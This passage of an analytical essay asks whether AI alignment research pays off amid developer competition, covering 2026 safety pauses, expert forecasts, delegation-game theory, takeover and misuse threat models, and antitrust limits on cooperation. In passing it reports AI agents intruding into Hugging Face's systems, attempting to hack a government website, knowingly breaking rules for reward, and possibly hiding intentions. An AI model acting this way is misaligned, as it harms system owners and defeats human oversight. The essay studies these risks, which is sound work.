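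UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has used the delay to move dozens of engineers from making models more capable to compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. It also reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, which makes the models harder to steal, and has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on security by January.

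This is the reverse of what Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum predicted about a racing developer's staff. How much the delay hurts Anthropic is less clear. It is at least six weeks, which is shorter than the two-month lead at the low end of Greenblatt's Plan C. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to make up part of the lost time. The company had also just raised about $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record. A short delay does less harm to a firm with that much money and a place at the front of the field than to one struggling to catch up.

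The delay is also compatible with Anthropic's February policy. Anthropic had stopped promising to pause regardless of what its competitors did, but it had not promised to keep going. A company can drop a binding commitment because of competition and still hold back when it thinks its position allows, but outsiders cannot count on it to do so.

Anthropic's new waiting period suggests how much competition still limits its restraint. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research that would make later models more capable. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Amodei wants the law to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. That is four to six times as long as Anthropic's own wait, which the company calls an experiment,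 though the two rules may not apply to exactly the same models.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has given another reason why a competitor might invest in alignment. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he wrote that monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing) and alignment will be what limits progress in the immediate term. If he is right, a company that makes its models easier to monitor can resume training sooner than a rival that does not, and safety research becomes part of the competition. This is close to the argument in *Want to win the AGI race?*, which depended on somebody having the power to refuse deployment, a power that OpenAI's own management held in September.

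### What outsiders have checked

Outsiders have confirmed more about the failures than about the pauses. Hugging Face found the intrusion into its systems. METR, which tests advanced AI models, published an independent investigation of the incident, and Rendall and colleagues cite that investigation as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Transluce, another research organisation, examined attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. It found tactics like those of OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to them.

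Customers and testing companies can also see whether a product has a safeguard. Another company, not Anthropic, measured the fall in Fable 5's science score. Outsiders cannot observe in the same way whether a company has held off on a training run, or whether engineers who moved to a safety team are doing useful work there. The number of vulnerabilities fixed, the isolated computers and the competitive harm from OpenAI's September pause are all the companies' own claims.

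AI companies have reasons to make such claims. An announcement about safety may reassure customers and governments, and a leading company may benefit from rules that slow its rivals. These incentives don't mean the pauses were invented, but they do mean the record is stronger evidence that companies sometimes act on safety findings than of how much they gave up.

OpenAI wants developers to agree on levels of capability beyond which they must show that their safeguards are sufficient. It has offered to publish its models' perplexity, which might help measure capability alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI calls it its closest approximation of a model's IQ. But OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard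 to compare between companies and misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

### How much cooperation is there?

Leading developers now publicly discuss slowing down together. A public letter had called on the industry to prepare to "pace the frontier" if necessary, and in September Amodei published an essay arguing that developers should slow down to give safety measures time to catch up. Altman agreed and pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to let independent evaluators work inside the company (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026).

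Developers give up very little by endorsing a slowdown, and the endorsements have limits. Amodei himself considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, calling in August for measures that speed up American innovation and slow the country's geopolitical rivals.

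OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about how to get all developers to show restraint. OpenAI proposes common standards among developers but does not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that did not comply. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, considers voluntary measures insufficient and wants a law that would let government agencies or licensed testers block a dangerous model.

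The most prominent agreement so far is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord may improve how each company manages risk, but in Gan's model it leaves the incentive to race unchanged.

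Some binding rules exist. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, and to reduce and report the risks they find. In the United States, the states have led on regulation while federal politicians argue over whether federal law should override state rules. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

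Competition law may discourage some cooperation that companies would otherwise choose. Felstead notes that until 2024 two federal agencies had joint guidelines on when competitors could work together. Anthropic has asked regulators to clarify which kinds of safety coordination are lawful. An agreement among rivals to pause development is particularly awkward because it could look like an agreement to restrict output. Companies without formal agreements may therefore still be willing to make them.

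Governments have not gone as far as companies. After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and a dialogue on very advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Discussing incidents may build some trust, but it does not commit either country to any restraint.

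Rendall and colleagues nevertheless doubt that the United States and China are in a full race. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They find little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they note that the US government has repeatedly relaxed its limits on exports of advanced chips. They worry that American talk of a race could persuade China to join one.

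This makes 2026 a mild test of premise 2. Developers compete hard for customers and money, but they still share some norms, and their leaders can call for restraint without being ridiculed. The pauses show that safety findings can change what companies do under these conditions, but they are weaker evidence about a developer that believes its rivals have abandoned all caution, or about a government that fears losing a war.

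### What people expected

In late 2025, before most of these events, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, and can revise their answers over several rounds. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", defined as developers or states racing to build and deploy AI in a way that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems.

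Competitive dynamics tied for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments added no new measures against AI risk. A catastrophe here means harm such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, so it includes events far less severe than human extinction.

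The experts thought that practical and cost-effective efforts by companies and governments would cut this risk by more than half, to about 7%. That is a larger proportional fall than for dangerous AI capabilities, which went from 21.5% to about 12%. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the efforts vague, and different experts may have imagined anything from better testing to new laws. The estimate therefore cannot show how much technical work would achieve without cooperation. Saeri and colleagues argue that voluntary action by developers is not enough, because a company that slows down bears the burden while everyone benefits.

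Forecasts of what companies would do are rarer. In December 2022, Christiano debated the question with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. Christiano predicted that AI companies would put 5% to 50% of their total investment into alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked. Alfour, who expected a race to the bottom, predicted 1% to 5%.

The events of 2026 do not settle whether Alfour or Christiano was right. Anthropic has said how many people it is moving, but calculating the share of its investment that goes to alignment also requires knowing the size of the company and what it spends on computing power. If 150 people moved, they would be 5% of a staff of 3,000 but 3% of a staff of 5,000. Many of those moving are going into compliance and security, which not everyone would count as alignment. Alfour had already said that it is hard to tell spending on alignment from spending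 to save face after a small accident. He worried more that even generous funding would not produce research that solves the problem. Christiano replied that that judgement depends on what one thinks useful alignment research looks like.

They also disagreed about warning signs. Christiano thought that frightening evidence, such as tests in which an AI had a real chance of seizing control, would persuade the leading companies to slow down. Alfour expected laboratory demonstrations to leave people unmoved, and he thought that a dangerous system would not misbehave in the real world until it had enough power to succeed. In 2026, AI systems misbehaved in the real world while people could still stop them, and OpenAI responded by pausing. This favours Christiano's view of how companies react to evidence they can see, but the incidents do not rule out the systems Alfour feared, which would hide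 their intentions.

The two were closer on delay. Christiano expected three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and one to two years in his typical bad scenario. Alfour broadly agreed, citing as a main reason that the leading companies were worried about the danger. So far, Anthropic has announced a delay of at least six weeks, and OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's November statement does not give the length of the September pause. Adding the pauses together would exaggerate their effect, because a pause at one company delays the most advanced AI only if no rival moves ahead in the meantime.

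## Is aligned AI enough if developers still do not cooperate?

Even if every developer aligned its systems successfully, competition between them might still end in catastrophe, in which case alignment research would have succeeded without making anyone safe. Evidence that companies use safety methods does not address this version of the objection.

### Dangers that alignment leaves in place

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks, and alignment by itself removes only one of them, takeover by misaligned AGI. They argue that the other four, which are misuse, preventive war, accumulating disruption and a gradual handover of power to AI, call largely for social responses. For example, a preventive war is more likely if a state close to AGI cannot credibly promise not to use it for domination, and an agreement between the United States and China could give the loser of a race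 less reason to start a war. Social responses such as laws take time however fast AI improves, and racing developers have reasons to keep secret the facts that public debate depends on.

AI could, for example, help a state find its enemy's nuclear warheads and submarines. The enemy would then fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack, and might launch them in response to an ambiguous warning. Aligning the AI would not remove this danger, since the AI would be doing what its military wanted.

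How much alignment lowers the total risk therefore depends on how much of that risk comes from misaligned takeover. The following probabilities are invented and assume that the five dangers are independent. If takeover has a 20% chance and the other four dangers have a 5% chance each, the chance of at least one is 35%, and perfect alignment lowers it to 19%. If takeover has a 5% chance and the others 10% each, perfect alignment lowers the total only from 38% to 34%. The dangers may not be independent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that misuse may become more likely if takeover turns out to be unrealistic, presumably because an AI that reliably obeys is a better tool for a would-be dictator. And if aligned AI helps people deal with the other four dangers, alignment lowers the total risk by more than in these examples.

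### Firms that obey their owners

Andrew Critch thinks most of the risk of human extinction from advanced AI comes from how systems and institutions interact, rather than from individual systems that defy their users. He illustrates this with a story about automated companies.

In the story, companies that let AI run them make deals faster than their competitors. They trade more and more with one another, in materials, construction and electricity, until they form a network that needs nothing from companies outside it. At first, each company's board meets its AI chief executive regularly to check that its plans are what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them, even if the AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer all companies to keep the meetings, but no board wants to be the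 only one that does, and competition law makes an agreement harder. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need, and nobody can stop them.

Critch thinks that giving everyone a more obedient AI could hasten such an outcome, because it makes each person or company more powerful without making them any better at living together. He would rather build systems that also fit into society, by being transparent and by being visibly fair and useful to people other than their users.

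He also doubts that reliability research makes deployed AI much safer. He assumes that companies release a system once it is reliable enough, so better research mostly brings the release forward. For example, a company might require a reliability score of 80 for a system that starts at 50 and gains 2 points a month. It releases the system after 15 months. If research adds 10 points at the start, the company releases the system after 10 months, still with a score of 80.

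One critic suggested to Critch that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. Suppose the company releases its system when reliability and speed add up to 130, and speed starts at 50 and gains 1 point a month. Without the research, the company waits 10 months and releases a system with a reliability of 70. With the research, it waits just under 7 months and releases one with a reliability of 73, so about a third of the improvement reaches users. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in these decisions that he can treat it as the only factor.

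OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra fits Critch's account fairly well, since research that made the model behave as intended would probably have let the company release it sooner. But the decision also suggests that safety can be part of the level of alignment a company requires before release. Critch expects companies to set that level according to their own competitive advantage, which may not keep everyone else safe.

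### Christiano's reply

Christiano objected that the AI systems in Critch's story are badly misaligned. An aligned company would also automate fully, trade with the other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would use the proceeds for its shareholders, who need to eat and breathe. Competition may explain why companies produce and invest so much, but not why their owners never get anything back.

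If food and oxygen were running out, an aligned AI would work hard to secure them. Before it came to that, it would explain the danger to the board and ask for help in avoiding it. For Christiano, a standard example of misalignment is an AI that keeps the board content from day to day while moving further from what the board really wants. He concludes that aligning each system better with its user would largely solve the problem in the story. It would also make the boards' choice easier, because they would give up less speed to stay in control.

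Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. His AI chief executives start out well aligned but become less so because their boards ask them to move faster. He also warned against treating "almost perfectly aligned" as "perfectly aligned", because 0.9999 raised to the millionth power is practically zero. An AI that makes the decision its board would want 99.99% of the time has about a 90% chance of doing so a thousand times in a row and almost no chance of doing so a million times in a row. That is alarming if a single bad decision is fatal, but much less so if the board can notice and reverse bad decisions.

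The two agree on more than this suggests. Christiano accepts that aligned systems are not automatically good at bargaining and that better cooperation would help with many dangers. Critch says success requires being good at both alignment and cooperation. He also accepts that, in the long run, supporting humans would cost an advanced economy very little. But he thinks companies that ignore human interests could gain a decisive advantage early on, while automated firms are still overtaking the rest.

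To make his case, Critch would have to show that staying in control hurts a company so much that even an AI acting in its owners' real interests would advise them to give up control. Christiano would have to show that the harm to the company stays small even during the early period, and that owners can respond usefully to their AI's warnings.

Another participant in the discussion gave a reason to expect the latter. A few governments control most of the world's economic and military power, and they have gone to war over much less than human extinction. If their AI advisers honestly told them that competition was about to kill everyone, including themselves, they could force companies to slow down and would need agreement from only a handful of other governments. A sceptic replied that leaders might trust advisers that are honest but incompetent. Military AIs on both sides might sincerely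 recommend threats of automatic retaliation, misjudge each other, and start a war too fast for anyone to stop. The other participant doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand such decisions to systems so bad at predicting the result.

### Two loyal AIs, two losing owners

The boards' predicament has a mathematical form. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study situations in which several people, called principals, each hand over their decisions to an AI agent, and the agents then deal with one another. They measure four things on a scale from 0 to 1:

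- **Individual alignment** is how similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are opposite.
- **Individual capability** is how close an agent comes to the best possible response to what the others do.
- **Collective alignment** is how similar the agents' preferences are to one another's.
- **Collective capability** is how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best possible outcome the agents manage to close, whether through contracts, communication, norms or anything else.

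In this invented game, two firms each have an AI that decides whether to check its major decisions with the board or skip the checks. The first number in each cell is the benefit to Firm 1's owners, and the second is the benefit to Firm 2's.

| | Firm 2 checks | Firm 2 skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 checks | 10, 10 | 0, 11 |
| Firm 1 skips | 11, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each AI has exactly the same goals as its owners, and neither makes mistakes. If Firm 2 checks, Firm 1 gets 11 by skipping and 10 by checking. If Firm 2 skips, Firm 1 gets 1 by skipping and 0 by checking. An honest and competent AI therefore skips, and so does its rival. Each firm's owners get 1, but they would have gotten 10 if both AIs had checked.

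Making the AIs more loyal cannot help, because they are already perfectly loyal. The loss can also be nearly total. Suppose each firm got 1,000 if both checked, 1,001 if it alone skipped, and still only 1 if both skipped. Both would skip, and their owners would lose 99.9% of what they could have had. Sourbut and colleagues prove more generally that, even with perfect individual alignment and capability, the only equilibrium of a two-player game can be arbitrarily close to the worst result.

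A contract would solve the problem. If the AIs could bind their firms to pay a penalty of 2 for skipping, a firm whose rival checks would get 9 by skipping and 10 by checking. A firm whose rival skips would get −1 by skipping and 0 by checking, so both AIs would check.

Technical work can also change the payoffs. In the table, a firm that checks while its rival skips gets nothing. If cheaper oversight raised that payoff to 5, an aligned AI would check even if its rival skipped, so both firms skipping would no longer be an equilibrium. If it also reduced the payoff for skipping alone from 11 to 9, each AI would check whatever the other did. Critch's story resembles the original table, while Christiano expects something closer to the altered versions. They disagree partly about the size of the alignment tax, which determines how much a careful firm loses to a careless one.

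### How the four measures combine

Sourbut and colleagues show that no single measure guarantees a good outcome. One can hold any three of them fixed and construct a game in which the fourth takes any value. They also derive an upper limit on the principals' welfare loss, meaning how far their average benefit falls short of the best possible average:

loss ≤ (4K/n) × Σ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r × [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC) × (w* − w₀)] + R

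In the part before the first plus sign, n is the number of principals, IAᵢ is the individual alignment of agent i, mᵢ is the strength of its principal's preferences, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures differences in preferences. This part is zero if every agent is perfectly aligned.

The part in square brackets measures how badly the agents do by their own standards. Their best achievable average is w*, their average in the worst equilibrium without mistakes is w₀, and their average in the worst equilibrium with their actual level of mistakes is w_ε. CC is their collective capability, and r converts the agents' units into the principals'. R corrects for agents that give some principals too much weight relative to others, and disappears if the weights are right.

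In the game with two firms, the AIs are perfectly aligned, make no mistakes and use the same units as their owners, so the limit on the owners' loss reduces to (1 − CC) × (w* − w₀). The AIs cannot cooperate, so CC is 0 and the limit is 10 − 1 = 9, which is exactly what the owners lose. If the AIs could close half of the gap between w₀ and w*, CC would be 0.5 and the limit would be 4.5.

Because the formula's terms are added together, improving individual alignment lowers the limit on the loss by the same amount however well the agents cooperate, provided nothing else in the formula changes. This counts against the idea that alignment is worthless without cooperation. But a lower limit does not always mean a lower loss. If both AIs had a flaw that made them insist on checking with the board, both firms would get 10, and correcting the flaw would reduce that to 1. Nobody should rely on flaws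 to help in this way, but the example shows that alignment can backfire when the AIs' flaws are the only thing preventing a harmful contest.

The correction R matters because agents can be perfectly aligned and cooperate perfectly, yet still choose a poor compromise. Suppose one deal gives two principals 6 each, for a total of 12, and another gives the first principal 7 and the second 1, for a total of 8. If the first principal's AI scores every outcome on a scale ten times as large, which leaves its preferences unchanged, the totals become 66 and 71, and AIs that maximise their combined score choose the second deal. The result is lopsided, even though neither principal can do better without making the other worse off.

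Sourbut and colleagues also simulated random games with about ten outcomes each. When they increased one measure and held the others at 0.9, the principals' average welfare rose, and this was true of every measure. Because the games were not modelled on AI companies, the results do not show which measure matters most in a real race. The theory also assumes that principals hand over all decisions and cannot act themselves. It therefore excludes the step that Christiano's reply depends on, in which an AI warns its owners and they change the rules.

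### When anyone can order an attack

In Critch's story, people lose control gradually through decisions that each seem reasonable. Seth Herd fears something more sudden. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he argues that the first aligned AGIs will probably follow orders, because this is easier to achieve than giving an AI good values of its own and because the people who run AGI projects like power. The number of people who control an AGI will then grow unless someone uses an early one to stop others from building more, which could be difficult and bloody.

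Herd expects that these AGIs can improve themselves. Anyone who controls one could order it to hide, build factories in secret, make itself more intelligent and develop new weapons until it can defeat everyone else. He thinks that whoever attacks first will probably win. Decent people will hesitate to give such orders, so the attacker is likely to be among the worst of the people who control an AGI.

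The danger grows with the number of controllers and with time. To use invented numbers, if each controller has an independent 1% chance per year of ordering an attack, the risk in the first year is 5% with five controllers and 63% with a hundred. With five controllers, the risk would also reach 63% after 20 years. Herd reached a similar view after discussing the essay with readers. He thinks humanity could survive for a while if a few governments controlled all the AGIs, but not indefinitely.

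One commenter objected that if the first attack is likely to win, then using an early AGI to stop all rivals should also be feasible, because it amounts to the same thing. Herd replied that this could succeed and still be very destructive, and that the wrong person might do it. He also gave reasons for hope. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and nobody has started a nuclear war so far. A small group with similar values could act together, and leaders who see the danger clearly might declare a moratorium and share the benefits of AGI widely to win other governments' support.

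Herd believes that people can solve this kind of alignment, so he was unsure whether to keep helping until he better understood the likely consequences. He worries that solving it could be harmful as well as insufficient, because the attacker in his scenario needs an AI that reliably obeys. But this conclusion depends heavily on attack being easier than defence. If defenders with aligned AGIs could find hidden factories or survive a first strike, having more AGI controllers would not make disaster nearly certain.

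### A future nobody chose

Competition can also shape the world over centuries without any attack. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls the result an evolutionary future, where competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

His historical example is farming. It produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support more people and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to leave, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases, so most people would probably have rejected the change if they could, but no one could choose on behalf of humanity. Similarly, if AI systems that can copy and modify themselves compete for work, the most competitive might gradually replace those that still care about what their creators wanted.

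Assadi describes three ways to avoid this:

- A **world government** could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but that nobody wants.
- **Strong multilateral coordination** could achieve the same without a central authority. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited their numbers, rotated through the fishing spots, and enforced the rules themselves.
- A **strong defensive advantage** would let a community ignore its competitors. Hunter-gatherers on some remote islands kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

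If an evolutionary future is certain without any of these, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no defensive advantage)

where each probability assumes that the conditions before it have failed. With values of 80%, 60% and 70%, the result is 34%. To get it below 1%, someone who was equally confident in all three would have to give each of them a chance of nearly 80%. Assadi's point is that it takes a lot of confidence about the distant future to dismiss the possibility. He doesn't recommend rushing into a world government to prevent it, since a global tyranny could be both worse and very stable.

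### Insufficient or useless?

Assadi's calculation applies only if humanity does not die out or lose control to AI first. Alignment can still help by making that condition more likely, even when it is not enough. Suppose misaligned AI has a 40% chance of taking over, and that otherwise there is a 34% chance of an evolutionary future. Humanity then has about a 40% chance of avoiding both. If alignment research lowers the chance of a takeover to 10%, the chance of avoiding both rises to 59%. The chance of an evolutionary future also rises, from 20% to 31%, because humanity is more likely to survive long enough to have one.

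The gain shrinks as the other conditions become less likely. If humanity has only a 5% chance of avoiding an evolutionary future after escaping takeover, the same research raises its overall chance of avoiding both from 3% to 4.5%. The gain is zero only if the other conditions have no chance of being met, and even then an evolutionary future could be much better than a takeover. Assadi defines such a future by the lack of choice and leaves open how good or bad it would be.

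By the same calculation, a researcher may do more good by working on cooperation when takeover is unlikely and the other conditions probably won't hold. With a 10% chance of takeover and a 5% chance that the other conditions hold, eliminating takeover would add half a percentage point. Raising the chance that the other conditions hold from 5% to 15% would add 9 points. Critch gives similar advice. He thinks companies already have strong reasons to make AI do what they want, so an additional researcher can do more good by working on how those companies bargain with one another. Christiano replied that few people are working on alignment now, that a field is hard to build in a hurry, and that companies may settle for systems that only appear to do what they want. If he is right, the chance of takeover is well above 10% and alignment work is worth more.

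The calculation treats alignment and the other conditions as separate, although one can affect the other. Assadi suggests that AGI could help people keep to a future they had chosen, because its goals need not change from one generation of leaders to the next. It could also help them negotiate. Both uses require an AI that people have good reason to trust, so some of the cooperation needed in addition to alignment may itself depend on alignment.

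## Can technical work make cooperation more or less likely?

The argument against alignment work takes the amount of cooperation as given and then asks how useful the research would be. But some research might change how much cooperation there is. If p is the probability that developers cooperate, then

total risk = p × (risk with cooperation) + (1 − p) × (risk in a race)

If the risk of an AI takeover is 7% with cooperation and 75% without it, Greenblatt's lowest and highest estimates, then research that makes cooperation one percentage point more likely lowers the total risk by about 0.7 points, even if nobody in a race ever uses it. Research that makes cooperation one point less likely raises the total risk by the same amount.

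### What holds an agreement together

In the prisoner's dilemma that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, two developers get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race, while a lone racer gets 4. Suppose the two agree to hold back, and inspections have a probability q of exposing cheating early enough for the other developer to start racing too. A cheater gets 2 if caught in time and 4 otherwise, for an average of 2q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 2q. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so the agreement holds if q is at least 50%.

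Technical work could help by raising q, the chance of detecting a violation, or by lowering the alignment tax. If less burdensome safety methods let developers do more while they hold back, so that the payoff from keeping the agreement is 3.5, a 25% chance of detection is enough to make keeping it worthwhile. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a low alignment tax can make up for weak inspections.

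Evidence of danger might persuade a government that sees none, though inspections will not. Such evidence is more likely to persuade if rivals can reproduce it, because they have little reason to trust a warning from a competitor who would benefit if they slowed down. The events of 2026 give this some support. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face, which METR had independently investigated, in the call for a slowdown that rival chief executives endorsed. But this evidence came from an accident, and no laboratory demonstration has yet produced an agreement to hold back.

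### Research that rivals can share

Rival states may want to make AI safer together but fear what the other side will learn. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines how serious four risks of joint research would be in each of four areas. The research could make the most advanced AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give a partner an opening for sabotage.

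| Area | Example | A main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware and security |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A state could push for standards that favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner could use it to develop harmful systems |
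| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | Partners could learn secrets, or ways to get more out of a model |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols less risky than the other two, though they did not advise against working on those. Protocols mostly record what everybody already knows. Verification checks a claim somebody has already made, so it need not make any system more capable. The parties can also limit what an inspector learns. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, lets countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

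An evaluation is supposed to find out something new about a model, and testers need to get the best possible performance out of it. Some of their techniques are directly useful for building better products. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" improves its results on many tasks, and some developers now put this instruction into their reasoning models.

A state that helps design a verification method could hide a flaw in it, then use the flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such methods in public and paying people who find flaws.

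They compared only the risks of joint research and left its benefits for later work. This matters because protocols may be easy to share but do little to sustain an agreement. A common definition of an AI incident, for example, would not reveal a secret training run. Methods that might reveal one are at an early stage and would have to withstand physical tampering with the chips. States cannot sign an agreement that depends on these methods until somebody has developed them, so technical work on them now could be valuable even if developers refuse to cooperate today.

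Enemies have cooperated on technical work before. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear tests, which helped them reach arms control agreements. In the early 1960s, the United States also gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war. A safety method can spread between rivals and reduce the danger without ending the race. Both countries kept adding warheads until the late 1980s.

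### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader in AI development could also offer technical knowledge in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models this exchange as a game between two states, one of which starts ahead.

In each period, both states decide whether to do AI research. Research costs 1, may produce a discovery, and may cause an accident that harms both sides. Each discovery has some chance of being the last one needed for transformative AI, which benefits the state that gets there first and harms the other in every later period. Earlier discoveries also have value, which the states split equally if both know about the discovery and which goes entirely to the leader if only the leader knows.

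Under the bargain, the laggard stops doing research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, the bargain ends and they go back to competing. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets a steady supply of technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents, since only one state is experimenting and the other receives technology that already works.

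In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, each ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period, reaching transformative AI first is worth 1 per period, and losing costs 4. A leader that withholds a discovery therefore keeps an extra 0.45 per period but risks a race in which the difference between winning and losing is 5. What happens depends on how far apart the two are:

- If the laggard is one discovery behind, it would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning.
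- If it is two behind, both states keep the bargain.
- If it is three or more behind, the leader stops sharing, because the laggard is no longer much of a threat.

This is called the Goldilocks effect. If ordinary discoveries are worth little enough, a wide gap prevents a race instead, because a laggard with almost no hope of winning will accept a bargain or give up.

Lowering the stakes can make cooperation harder. If the penalty for losing in the same example is 1 instead of 4, the laggard would accept the bargain whatever the gap, but the leader would never keep it.

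Sharing technology with a laggard is sometimes a more reliable way to keep it out of the race than paying it. Under a payment deal, the leader's advantage grows while the laggard stays out, and eventually the leader can safely stop paying. A laggard that foresees this won't agree to the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader cheats.

The bargain can also hold when monitoring is poor. Stafford and Trager considered one version in which the laggard can do research in secret and another in which the leader can hide its discoveries. In both versions, the two sides keep the bargain under some conditions. For example, secret research may not be worthwhile for the laggard if transformative AI is a long way off, especially since an accident would reveal it.

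Their real-world case is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and received help with civilian nuclear technology. But some scholars deny that the treaty was meant as this kind of trade, and some studies have found that states that receive civilian help are more likely to seek weapons. No states have tried the bargain with AI, so its effects there have only been modelled.

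The model also doesn't include separate spending on safety. But the knowledge the leader shares can include ways of operating a technology safely, so alignment research could give a leading state something to trade. Safety methods might be better to offer than general AI technology, which would leave the laggard with more powerful systems if the bargain collapsed.

### What competition law allows

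Unlike states, companies that want to cooperate must comply with competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts normally weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they usually skip this step and condemn the agreement if it fixes prices, divides markets or restricts output.

Felstead expects most safety collaboration to be lawful, including joint testing and the exchange of incident reports. Agreements to pause carry the most legal risk. He considers four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities:

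- A company that pauses on its own initiative, without any agreement, has little to fear.
- A contract in which rivals promise to pause together could count as an illegal restriction of output.
- An auditor who tests every company's models, and tells them all to pause if one fails, may cause the same problem. An independent auditor and objective tests would give the companies a better defence.
- A pause that the law requires does not violate competition law.

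Antitrust law mostly permits rivals to look for dangers together, but makes it risky for them to agree on the response a serious danger might require. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act keeps joint research from being automatically ruled illegal, but it doesn't cover agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests an exception for temporary pauses triggered by narrowly defined safety conditions.

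Legal uncertainty may also discourage lawful collaboration. A company can ask the Department of Justice whether it would challenge a plan, but the department may decline to say, and private parties can sue even if the government approves. Felstead believes fear of legal trouble is keeping AI companies from working together more closely, though he names no project they abandoned for this reason.

By autumn 2026, whether AI companies needed an antitrust exemption had become a political dispute. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that several current and former heads of the federal competition agencies doubted they did. The Department of Justice was reportedly considering new guidance. Its 2014 statement on cybersecurity could serve as a model for sharing technical warnings, but might not cover agreements about the pace of development. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to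 Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

While the dispute continued, OpenAI discussed safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The talks had been going on for several weeks by September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, and OpenAI's policy chief said the companies needed no waiver. But the talks did not appear to include a broad agreement to slow down. Two senators have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats such as loss of control over AI systems. Whether a joint slowdown needs special protection was still an open question in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors about it.

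### When learning about a rival backfires

Evaluations and inspections can reveal how capable a competitor is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that this can calm a race or make it worse. They adapt Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a team's performance k is its capability minus its spending on safety. In the new version the better performer is likely to win, but not certain to:

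probability that state 1 wins = e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

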